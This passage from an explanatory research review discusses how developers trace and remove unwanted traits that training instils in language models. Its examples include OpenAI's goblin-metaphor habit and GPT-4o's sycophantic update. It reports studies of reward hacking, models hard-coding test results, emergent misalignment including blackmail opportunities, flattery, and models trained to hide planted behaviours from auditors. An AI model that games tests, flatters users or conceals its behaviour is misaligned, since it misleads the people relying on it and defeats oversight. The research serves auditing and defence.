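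Refusal may be easier to trace partly because it depends on a particular kind of prompt. A model can learn to respond like an assistant from coding problems, but they seldom show how to handle a dangerous request. This cannot be the whole explanation, because validating feelings also depends on a particular kind of prompt. Fine-tuning seemed to teach that habit too, but filtering did not remove it from the mid-trained model.

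The type of training probably matters as well. In a preference pair where one answer refuses and the other complies, the contrast is directly about refusal, and much of what the answers share cancels out. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates everything in an answer, including its tone, format and length, so thousands of examples on other subjects can reinforce the same general habits.

Even refusal does not always respond to filtering. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for OLMo 2 7B. Deleting the examples that supposedly strengthened refusal lowered a safety score only from 0.84 to 0.83, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.81. Keeping the same prompts but rewriting their answers to comply lowered the score to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random examples. The selected examples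 were therefore good ones to rewrite, even though deleting them had little effect. In the OLMo 2 preference data, swapping labels also worked better than removing pairs, since a swapped pair trains the model toward the opposite preference.

### Why effects need not add up

Adding up the scores of individual examples can misstate their combined effect. Suppose 1,000 examples show a habit and any 200 of them are enough to teach it fully. Removing any one changes nothing, so each has a contribution of zero, although together they are the entire cause. Removing 500 also changes nothing, because the habit weakens only when fewer than 200 remain. The OLMo 3 results would look much like this if nearly any assistant data could bring out the same habits.

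The effect of an example can also depend on the rest of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a large effect in another.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured how much harmful examples differ in influence. They trained a fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores cut it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each experiment with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

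Training on the low-scoring examples alone still produced a misaligned model. The same examples could therefore increase misalignment by themselves and reduce it when mixed with worse ones, and no single score can describe both effects. Paulo and colleagues note that their method cannot show how different types of examples interact.

Their results may also explain why the judge did so well in Rosser and Lee's control. When all the examples were bad advice, removing those that a separate safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. When half the examples were good advice, the classifier did about as well as influence functions. Reading the text is often enough to tell harmful examples from harmless ones, but it is less reliable for finding which harmful examples affect the model most.

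Influence scores also depend on the model. Scores from two runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but correlations between different models were much lower and sometimes negative. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo 3's data using scores from Qwen or Llama models, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo 3's own scores. A developer who uses a different, cheaper model to find the examples responsible for a behaviour may therefore remove the wrong ones.

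## Testing an explanation by changing the training

Rankings of training examples, preference statistics and reward audits can all suggest a cause, but each relies on correlations within a single training history. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it made several changes at once, so the rise in sycophancy coincided with all of them. To separate their effects, the company would have had to retrain the model with one change left out.

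### Designing the experiment

The investigator should predict the size of the change before retraining. In the invented example, playfulness earns a reward of 1, β is 0.5, and creature metaphors rise from 2% to 9.0% of answers. If this reward is the cause, halving it should lower the fitness of a playful answer from exp(2) to exp(1), and creature metaphors should rise to only 4.6% of answers. If they still reach 8%, something else is producing most of the rise.

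Like the random-reward control, this test needs a shared starting checkpoint and several random seeds, and the two versions should differ only in the suspected cause. Suppose all three altered runs show less of the trait than all three original runs. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those, every run in one group shows more of the trait than every run in the other. Even if the alteration did nothing, complete separation in either direction would therefore occur 10% of the time. With five runs of each version, the probability falls to 2 in 252, or 0.8%. Sampling more answers from each run does not help, because all the answers from one run share the same random variation from training.

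Any large change to training may reduce a trait, so the investigator also needs a control run with an equally large change unrelated to the suspected cause. Finally, the investigator should measure general ability, because a damaged model may lose the trait along with its general abilities. This happened to one of the models that Rosser and Lee filtered.

| Intervention | What a fall in the trait suggests | Matching control |
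|---|---|---|
| Filter the data | The trait depended on the removed data | Remove the same amount at random |
| Subtract the trait's score from the reward | The reward favoured the trait | Subtract an unrelated score with the same spread |
| Steer activations during training | Training was pushing the model in that direction | Steer in a random direction by the same amount |
| Ask for the trait in the training prompt | Training was teaching the trait as a general habit | Add an unrelated instruction |

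### Taking a trait out of the training signal

Bhalla and colleagues describe all four interventions as ways of "explaining away" a trait. Filtering removes the part of the data that teaches the trait. The other three let something besides the model's weights account for it, so training is less likely to build it into the weights.

The simplest case to calculate is subtraction from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

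Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and λ sets the size of the correction. A probe or a sparse autoencoder feature can supply s. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2.0 and a flattery score of 3, while a plain answer has a reward of 1.6 and a flattery score of 1. With λ at 0.25, the corrected rewards are 2.0 − 0.75 = 1.25 and 1.6 − 0.25 = 1.35. With β at 0.1, the original rewards multiply the odds of the flattering answer over the plain one by exp(4), or about 55, while the corrected rewards multiply the odds of the plain answer over the flattering one by exp(1), or about 2.7.

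The two answers tie when λ is 0.2, and any larger value trains the model against flattery. A large enough penalty could suppress flattery even if the original reward had ignored it, so a drop in flattery doesn't prove that the original reward favored it. To make subtraction a test of the explanation, the investigator can estimate λ beforehand from the slope of reward on flattery among answers to the same prompt, with other traits held fixed. If flattery then falls to the predicted level, the result supports the explanation. If it falls below its rate at the starting checkpoint, the penalty has probably done more than remove the cause.

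In DPO, the correction goes inside the loss:

−log σ(z + λ[s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)])

where z is the difference in log ratios that DPO normally uses, multiplied by β. At the start of training z is 0, and the slope of the loss with respect to z has a size of 0.5. If the chosen answer shows so much more of the trait that the added term equals 2, the slope shrinks to 0.12. The trait already accounts for most of the label, so the pair pulls only about a quarter as hard on the weights.

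Steering changes the model's activations during training by replacing an activation h with h + mv, where v is a direction that represents a trait and m is the steering strength. When developers steer towards an unwanted trait, the added vector makes the trait likely without any change to the weights, and they remove the vector after training.

Training can also make the vector less effective. Bhalla and colleagues wanted to strengthen refusals of harmful requests, which DPO on Dolci had weakened. They first steered towards refusal while the model processed the chosen answers, but afterwards the same vector was less able to make the model refuse. Steering on the rejected answers, where the data discouraged refusal, worked better. A steering run may therefore fail because of how the investigator applied the vector, even if the suspected cause was right.

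### Asking for the trait during training

*Inoculation prompting* means asking for the unwanted trait in the training prompts, then leaving that instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. It wrote in Spanish without capitals when the training instruction asked for capitals instead.

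Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives Spanish a probability of 0.01. The choice of Spanish then adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the fine-tuning loss. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, Spanish adds only about 0.1, so fine-tuning does little to change the weights in favor of Spanish.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings, with at least five runs in most cases. In one setting, they trained a small Qwen base model entirely on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected result. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Four unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, were much less effective.

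Unrelated instructions are an essential control. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke examined seven setups and warn that results can mislead when training and test prompts differ, because a model may tie whatever it learns to the training prompt, even an arbitrary one, and show less of it once the prompt is gone. They found that rephrasing the inoculation prompt across examples reduces this effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and inoculation prompts did better than placebo prompts.

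A failed inoculation is weak evidence about the cause unless the prompt could elicit the trait before training. In most of the cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, prompts that elicited more of the trait before training also suppressed it better afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that several of its prompts often failed to elicit the trait. Small changes in wording also matter. To reduce sycophancy about mathematics, Wichers and colleagues told a model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

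The investigator should also check what behavior replaces the trait. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected users' false claims. Counting only how often a model agrees with the user would miss that failure.

### Planting traits and removing them

To test the four interventions on traits with a known cause, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters: goblin metaphors, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding a position on contested questions. For each trait, they rewrote 87,000 of the supervised fine-tuning answers (about 5%) to show it. They also had GPT-4.1-mini write new answers for 13,680 of Dolci's preference pairs (about 5%), so that the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral.

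The researchers planted the traits at both stages because the starting model showed some of them too rarely for DPO to amplify without harsher settings that damaged its general ability. After both stages, the model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions.

Bhalla and colleagues then repeated DPO with each intervention. Removing whole planted examples would have recreated the ordinary training run, so they filtered out individual words instead. Reward subtraction, steering and inoculation prompting reduced the traits fairly consistently, though by different amounts. Word filtering was less reliable for the four broad traits, which can affect the tone or content of a whole answer. It worked better for the goblin trait because it depends on particular words.

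These conditions were unusually favourable. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted preference answers and the examples the researchers used to build their trait detectors. On new examples from the same model, the detectors scored 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also knew exactly what to ask for in an inoculation prompt. For goblins, they requested the word three to six times as a metaphor for problems and edge cases. An investigator studying a natural trait has a vaguer description of it and no such supply of matched examples.

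Unplanted traits that the model learned from Dolci were harder to isolate. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, they often reduced emojis, tables and dashes as well. A fall in bold text would then not show that a preference for bold in particular had caused the model to use it. Using scores from sparse autoencoder features affected the other kinds of formatting less, but also removed less of the targeted kind.

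Every method largely failed to reduce some habits that appeared only on certain prompts. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce invented links, flattery about physics, the fish-killing stories and the ability to recognise benchmark questions. For each, they report the best of several interventions, which makes the results look better than a single planned test would. All four behaviours declined on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant, and Goodfire reports that even these did not return to their level before DPO.

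General sycophancy was already high before DPO. Increasing λ brought it back to roughly that level but no lower, and very large values only reduced general ability. In DPO, subtraction works only through pairs whose answers differ in the trait, and the researchers found few clearly sycophantic answers in Dolci outside the physics examples. This is consistent with most of the model's sycophancy coming from earlier training. It also means that a failed fix may not disprove an explanation, because the dataset may contain too few pairs that differ in the trait for the correction to work.

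### The same reward in a different context

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on whether the training prompt can prevent this misalignment.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. In the prompt, they hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. In the inoculated version, they also told the model that passing the tests was its only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They then measured misalignment outside the coding task. Eight of the ten measures came from conversations run by an automated auditor, and the other two gave the model chances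 to use blackmail or frame a colleague.

Both versions learned to hack. In the five ordinary runs that learned to hack, average misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, clearly higher than in models that had never learned to. With the inoculation prompt, scores stayed close to those of the models that had never hacked. The same reward for the same behaviour had different side effects depending on how the prompt presented the behaviour, so an investigator has to reproduce the prompts as well as the reward to reproduce the suspected cause.

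The evidence for this protection is mixed. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of tasks. They cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried supplying the context before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, all higher than in the five ordinary runs.

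The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. Documents that created a new association, between reward hackers and consequentialist ethics (which judges actions by their results), worked as intended. Models trained on them that then learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers. The contrast supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it. It does show that a model's stated view of a behaviour may be a poor guide to the effects of rewarding it.

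### Checking that the trait has gone

A retrained model may pass ordinary tests and still show the trait in situations that resemble its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answers as a Python string.

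Other apparent fixes gave similar results. Some models that were trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples still gave misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. In models trained with an inoculation prompt, instructions that resembled that prompt could trigger misalignment, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers reduced this problem but did not remove it.

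An investigator should therefore test the retrained model on both ordinary prompts and prompts that share the suspect data's format and subject. Otherwise, an intervention that confines a trait to certain contexts will look like one that removes it. This matters particularly for filtering, because a filter that misses some of the suspect data leaves a mixture much like the one in this experiment.

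### Searching for a planted trait without knowing what it is

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew which trait they were looking for. Blind audits remove that advantage. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They taught the models each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained them not to admit to it.

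An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model without being told the behaviour. It could then make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the audit 16 times for every model and set of tools.

| Tools given to the agent, besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
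| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must follow | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that examined the model's activations usually helped less than the best prompting tools. Even when a tool could provide useful evidence, the agent sometimes guessed wrong because it underused the tool or failed to distinguish the useful evidence from noise.

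The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned the behaviour from documents. The tool helped much less when the models had learned from example conversations. Success rates on planted traits may therefore be a poor guide to success on natural ones, which can come from weak signals spread across several stages of training. Success in these audits also meant naming the behaviour, which is easier than finding the part of training that produced it.

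An audit can also fail because the model barely has the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller Qwen models that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside the Llama models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven of the 13 passed.

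## A worked investigation: why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors that didn't need them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful personality. The evidence came in several steps, each of which ruled out some causes and left others open.

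### From one word to one personality

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need" and warn that raw counts are not enough without a baseline from texts with similar purposes. The 175% rise shows that something changed around the launch, but users might have asked for more fantasy stories. The habit was also easier to spot because it involved a word anyone could search for. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the goblins are the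 paperclips*, argues that most side effects of rewards, such as small shifts in formatting or confidence, are harder to spot.

With GPT-5.4 the mentions rose further, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality in ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

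(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a non-Nerdy one. If goblins had become popular across the internet, that would have affected all the personalities more evenly.

The concentration does not prove that training caused the habit. The personality works through a system prompt, instructions placed before the conversation, which tells the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". Even a model never trained on this prompt might respond to it with goblins, and people who choose Nerdy may ask more about games and fantasy. An investigator could separate these causes by giving GPT-5.4 and a checkpoint from before the personality training the same questions, with and without the Nerdy prompt. If the gap were already 78-fold at the earlier checkpoint, the personality training would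 not be needed to explain it.

### What the Nerdy reward favoured

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with either word.

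Because the comparison is between answers to the same task, the result can't be explained by some tasks both calling for creatures and earning high rewards. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. A result of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, 16 of them positive. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of 21 would be positive only 1.3% of the time. This calculation assumes the datasets are independent and leaves out the other rewards that Codex could have picked out, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 1.3% implies. OpenAI also doesn't report how much higher the creature answers scored, which an investigator would need to know to predict how far the habit should spread.

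The comparison does not hold playfulness fixed, so it cannot show whether the reward selects for goblins directly or only through playfulness. Rescoring each answer with the goblin replaced by an equally playful image would distinguish the two. If the reward favours creatures in particular, correcting that preference should be enough to fix the problem, but if it favours only playfulness, it will keep spreading whatever images the model's playful answers contain.

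### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers given under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of goblin mentions came from responses without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions over training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

Two rates can rise by the same factor and still be far apart. Suppose goblins appear in 2% of Nerdy answers and 0.025% of other answers. If both rates quadruple, they reach 8% and 0.1%, and the Nerdy rate is still 80 times the other. Training would produce this pattern if it added the same amount, δ, to the logit of "goblin" under every prompt. This would multiply the word's odds by exp(δ) everywhere, so δ = 1.39 would make the odds about four times as high.

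The model changed even without the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. We would expect this change if the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, as OpenAI concluded, but another part of training could have raised both rates together. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from shortly before OpenAI's account, includes the hypothesis that models trying to write well end up overusing one or two evocative tricks. The Nerdy reward stood out in the audit, which makes a separate cause of this kind less likely but does not rule it out.

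Experiments on small models show that the system prompt used in training can affect how much a habit carries over to other prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B on answers that all contained the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each copy. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. After training with the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt. Across four behaviours and 15 prompts, habits tended to carry over less when the training prompt moved the model's activations further from their default state.

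These results may be compatible with OpenAI's, though they seem to conflict, because the two teams used different scales. For three of the prompts, including the Nerdy line, Zhao and colleagues report an average rate of 0.4% under other prompts. That rate is low, but it could still be a large relative rise because ordinary answers hardly ever mention goblins.

Earlier training also affected how much the habit spread. When the model first learned the goblin habit with no system prompt, its rate under other prompts was 46.4%, and further training under one of the three prompts raised this to 68.0%. If OpenAI's models already used creature words in ordinary answers, later Nerdy training may have spread them more easily.

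These goblin experiments used imitation, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment in which a model could pass coding tasks by supplying its own fake test. It learned to cheat in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. They then added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers without a system prompt close to their original form. This cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt and preserved most of the gain in accuracy. A similar penalty in the goblin experiment lowered goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. Developers who want a personality to appear only when it is selected could try the same method.

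### After OpenAI withdrew the personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. Retiring the personality changed the prompts but not the model's weights, so it did not test whether the reward had caused the habit. If Nerdy's users had begun to get ordinary answers, total goblin mentions would have fallen to 0.333 / 0.975, or about 34% of their former level, whatever the cause.

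GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet its mentions of goblins rose again, so users' choice of personality cannot explain the increase. An instruction in ChatGPT is also unlikely to be the main cause, because *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that the ranking site Arena saw the same creature words in its own traffic.

OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it had identified the cause. When it searched the model's supervised fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The model could therefore have learned the habit by imitating these examples. But OpenAI gives no count and no comparison with the data for earlier models, so we don't know how much the examples contributed. It also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning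 still included the Nerdy reward.

OpenAI has since removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction not to mention creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the weights.

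### The experiment that would settle the cause

The published account doesn't describe retraining a model with only the Nerdy reward removed. If goblin mentions fell in such a run, that would be evidence that the reward had raised them. Measuring the fall under ordinary prompts would show how much of the wider habit came from that reward. To fix the problem, OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked.

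Four sets of runs could separate the two. The table gives invented rates of goblin mentions under ordinary prompts.

| | Creature examples kept in the data | Creature examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward kept | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Nerdy reward removed | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In this example, removing the reward halves the rate if the creature examples remain and cuts it by three-quarters if they are gone. Someone who ran only the first comparison would underestimate the reward's effect, because the examples sustain the habit even without the reward. Word filtering worked fairly well on the goblin trait that Bhalla and colleagues planted, but they knew which examples contained it.

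### How model outputs pass habits on

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a tic, so the model produces the tic more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the tic from them.

Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, and reinforcement learning triples the odds, raising the rate to about 3%. If the developers fine-tune a new model on a random sample of the trained model's answers, it will start at roughly 3%, and training it with the same reward would raise the rate to about 8%. If the developers drop the reward before training the new model, the rate stays near 3%, but an investigator who audited only the new model's rewards would not find the cause.

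This kind of inheritance doesn't require the two models to share any weights, because the new model learns the habit from text the old one wrote. A Llama model may have picked up its neutrality on immigration from GPT-3.5 this way. An inherited habit can also appear in more contexts than the original did. If developers pair answers that a model wrote under the Nerdy prompt with ordinary prompts, the new model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation.

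### Subliminal learning

Habits can also pass between models through text that contains no trace of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer containing anything but numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, then ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

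In one of their experiments, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When the researchers tested the model without the default system prompt, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a small Pythia model after full fine-tuning, so it is not always an artefact of LoRA.

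A short calculation shows why a shared starting model helps. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If a student with the same starting weights takes one small step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of that change with Δ is

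η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Learning to match the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. A student with other starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a compatible explanation in terms of activations. The teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector because that helps it predict the teacher's numbers. The vector's effect on numbers is specific to the model. Steering OLMo 3 with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

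Later evidence shows that a shared starting model is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table gives the share of runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and the median gain in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain, in points |
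|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The dependence may be weaker when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. In that setting, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the signal seems to come from the probabilities of animal words, which the student can learn from even if the text never mentions an animal.

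Skills can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and its accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to 59.8%. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

OpenAI found creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, so ordinary imitation is a simpler explanation for the goblins than subliminal learning, which OpenAI did not identify as the cause. Subliminal learning is still possible if OpenAI's successive models share starting weights or learn from one another's output probabilities, and deleting every mention of goblins from the data would not block it. To test for it, OpenAI could train two copies of a model on lists of numbers, one copy on lists from a teacher model that often mentions goblins and the other on lists from the same teacher before it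 picked up the habit. Prose without creature words would be a poorer test, because a playful style could itself lead the model to mention goblins.

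## Selection by developers and users: tests, rankings and releases

Developers train many versions of a model and release few of them. The versions may differ in their data, reward weights or only random seeds. Developers choose among them partly by benchmarks, trials with users and public rankings, so these can shape the released model without contributing to a gradient. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious in the data or the rewards should therefore ask which versions the developers rejected, and why.

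### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions of a model and scores each one with a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be on average 2.0 standard deviations, or about 20 points, above the versions' true level. On a fresh test, the expected lead of the version with that score is zero.

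If true quality also varies between versions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. The winner then scores about 28 points above average, and half of that lead comes from higher true quality.

Test scores can also depend on traits other than quality. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how often each version flatters users, a winner that scores 2.0 standard deviations above the mean will on average be 0.5 × 2.0, or one standard deviation, above the mean in flattery. This is indirect selection again, acting on whole models instead of answers.

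Choosing one version out of 27 has a limited effect because it supplies at most log₂ 27, or about 4.8, bits of information, far less than a large set of preference pairs can. But developers often build the next version from the data and methods of the one they chose, so small shifts can add up over a series of releases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o went through both kinds of selection, first in training and then at release. OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately, combines the promising ones in a single model and evaluates the result. This update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Testing the changes separately could not reveal their combined effects, such as weakening the influence of the main reward.

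In review, the combined model did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of other users. The small group who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had previously discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but its release process had no test for it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

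The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

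The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's A/B tests also track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users sometimes click thumbs-up on flattery, their clicks could favour flattering answers during training and then the flattering version in the trial.

The training and the release decision need separate explanations. Even if the fresher data had caused all the flattery, the A/B test could still have favoured the flattering version. And a test for sycophancy could have stopped the release without any change to the training. To study the release decision, OpenAI could measure flattery in all the candidate versions and check whether the ones it released flattered more than the ones it rejected. Its two accounts don't include that comparison. The release decision is still better documented than the training, because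 OpenAI says directly that it launched the model because of users' positive signals, but offered only an early assessment of the training.

### What happens when user feedback becomes a reward

Meta has run the kind of controlled comparison missing from the GPT-4o case. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer, and which only about 0.1% of answers receive. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive it, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this prediction. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

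| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in actual Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also learned to say goodbye. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Per million answers, it received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and produced about 21,000 more answers containing "bye".

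Only one weight changed, so this is good evidence that a reward built from users' reactions can change a model's personality. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because Han and colleagues measured tone and goodbyes, not whether the model endorsed users' mistakes. They did find that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

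Developers can also use the same reward model to choose between versions without training on its scores. Across ten earlier versions that Meta had not directly optimised for hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score to block releases predicted to receive fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. This rule would favour cheerful versions even if no developer had trained for cheerfulness.

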